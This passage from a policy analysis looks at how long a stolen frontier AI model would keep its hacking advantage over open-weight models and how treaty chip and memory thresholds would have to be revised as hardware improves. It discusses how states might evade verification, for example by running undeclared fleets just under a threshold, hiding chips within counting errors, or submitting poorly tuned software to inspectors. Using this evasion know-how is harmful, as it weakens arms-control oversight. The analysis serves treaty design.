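The lag in hacking is longer. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at six to seven months in October 2026, based on GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found a lag of four to seven months in July, down from six to ten through most of 2025. The four-month figure came from 70 narrow tasks and the seven-month figure from simulated networks, of which AISI had only a few. The two organisations use different tests, so the October figure doesn't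 show that the lag has started to grow again.

An average lag can also hide sudden jumps. AISI warned that its result doesn't predict how soon open models will match Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which made unusually large advances in April. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open model for hacking when it was released, but significantly weaker than the strongest closed American models. The jump from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra on Zero Energy was equally sudden. Against a network like Zero Energy, a stolen model could keep its whole advantage until an open model made the same jump, then lose it almost at once.

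For easier work, a stolen frontier model may already have no advantage over open models. Epoch AI reports that the open model GLM-5.3 used published Firefox fixes that hadn't yet reached users to build working attacks on six releases, for about $1,000 each. That is half the cost of Mythos Preview's Windows attacks, though the targets were different. Open models can also be much cheaper to use: on tasks that both models always solved, Claude Opus 4.5 cost AISI $12.50 per task and the open model V4 Pro cost 28 cents. Some of that difference is Anthropic's margin, which a thief wouldn't pay.

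The lead starts to run out as soon as the developer releases the model, while the thief may still be getting it to work. A month of tuning would use up about a sixth of a six-month lead.

A treaty that stopped large training runs could preserve closed models' lead over open ones for years. Closed developers would stop moving ahead, but open developers would lose their main way of catching up. They might still close part of the gap by distilling closed models or doing research on small models. If they didn't, a model stolen shortly before the treaty could remain among the strongest in the world for as long as the treaty held. It would still lose some of its value as defenders fixed the flaws it could find.

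### Thresholds fixed in numbers of chips

A treaty's chip threshold would therefore matter most in the situation where a stolen model stays useful longest. With a threshold of 1,000 H100-equivalents, a state could now make about 1,500 break-in attempts a day without declaring its fleet. In the shrinking case, a fleet of the same size could make 13,000 a day after two years. To keep the number at 1,500, negotiators would have to cut the threshold by two-thirds each year, to about 115 after two years. The MIRI draft would slow this growth by restricting research into more efficient chips, but existing chip designs would still spread, and a state could improve its serving software in secret.

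Faster chips don't weaken a limit on memory, because 1,280 GB can't hold a 5-trillion-parameter model at 4 bits at any speed. But the limit becomes less useful as smaller models catch up with larger ones. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough for consumer graphics cards matched the performance of frontier models within a year or less. A memory limit could keep a particular stolen model out of undeclared clusters for a long time, but it couldn't keep out the same abilities if someone distilled them into a smaller model. A training ban would slow distillation but not stop it, because some useful distillation takes little compute.

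As the world's stock of chips grows, a fleet of a given size also becomes harder to notice. The amount of new computing capacity sold each quarter doubles about every nine months, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. If the world's total kept growing 2.6-fold a year, the 15 million H100-equivalents of January 2026 would become about 100 million two years later. A 0.1 percent counting error would then hide about 100,000 H100-equivalents, up from 15,000 in January 2026.

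Existing rules offer some examples of how to revise thresholds. The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission change the training threshold as algorithms and hardware improve, without passing a new law. Biden's revoked executive order required the Commerce Department to update its reporting conditions regularly. The MIRI draft's emergency power to lower the threshold is quicker, but the United States or China could veto any lasting change.

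A treaty could avoid the veto by scheduling reductions in the threshold in advance, so that a state would need the others' consent to stop one. But the rate is hard to choose. Cutting the threshold by two-thirds a year fits the shrinking case but would be pointless in the growing one, where the fleet soon exceeds even the original threshold.

Negotiators could also define the threshold by how much inference a group of chips can do, measured each year on an agreed open model. That would capture gains that H100-equivalents miss. But the result would depend heavily on software, as AMD's hundredfold improvement shows, and a state could submit poorly tuned software to make its chips look weaker. Memory and peak speed are cruder measures, but inspectors can read them from a chip's specifications.

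Any lower threshold would also require inspectors to find more sites, including smaller ones. A threshold of eight H100s would bring single servers under the treaty once their chips were slightly better than an H100.
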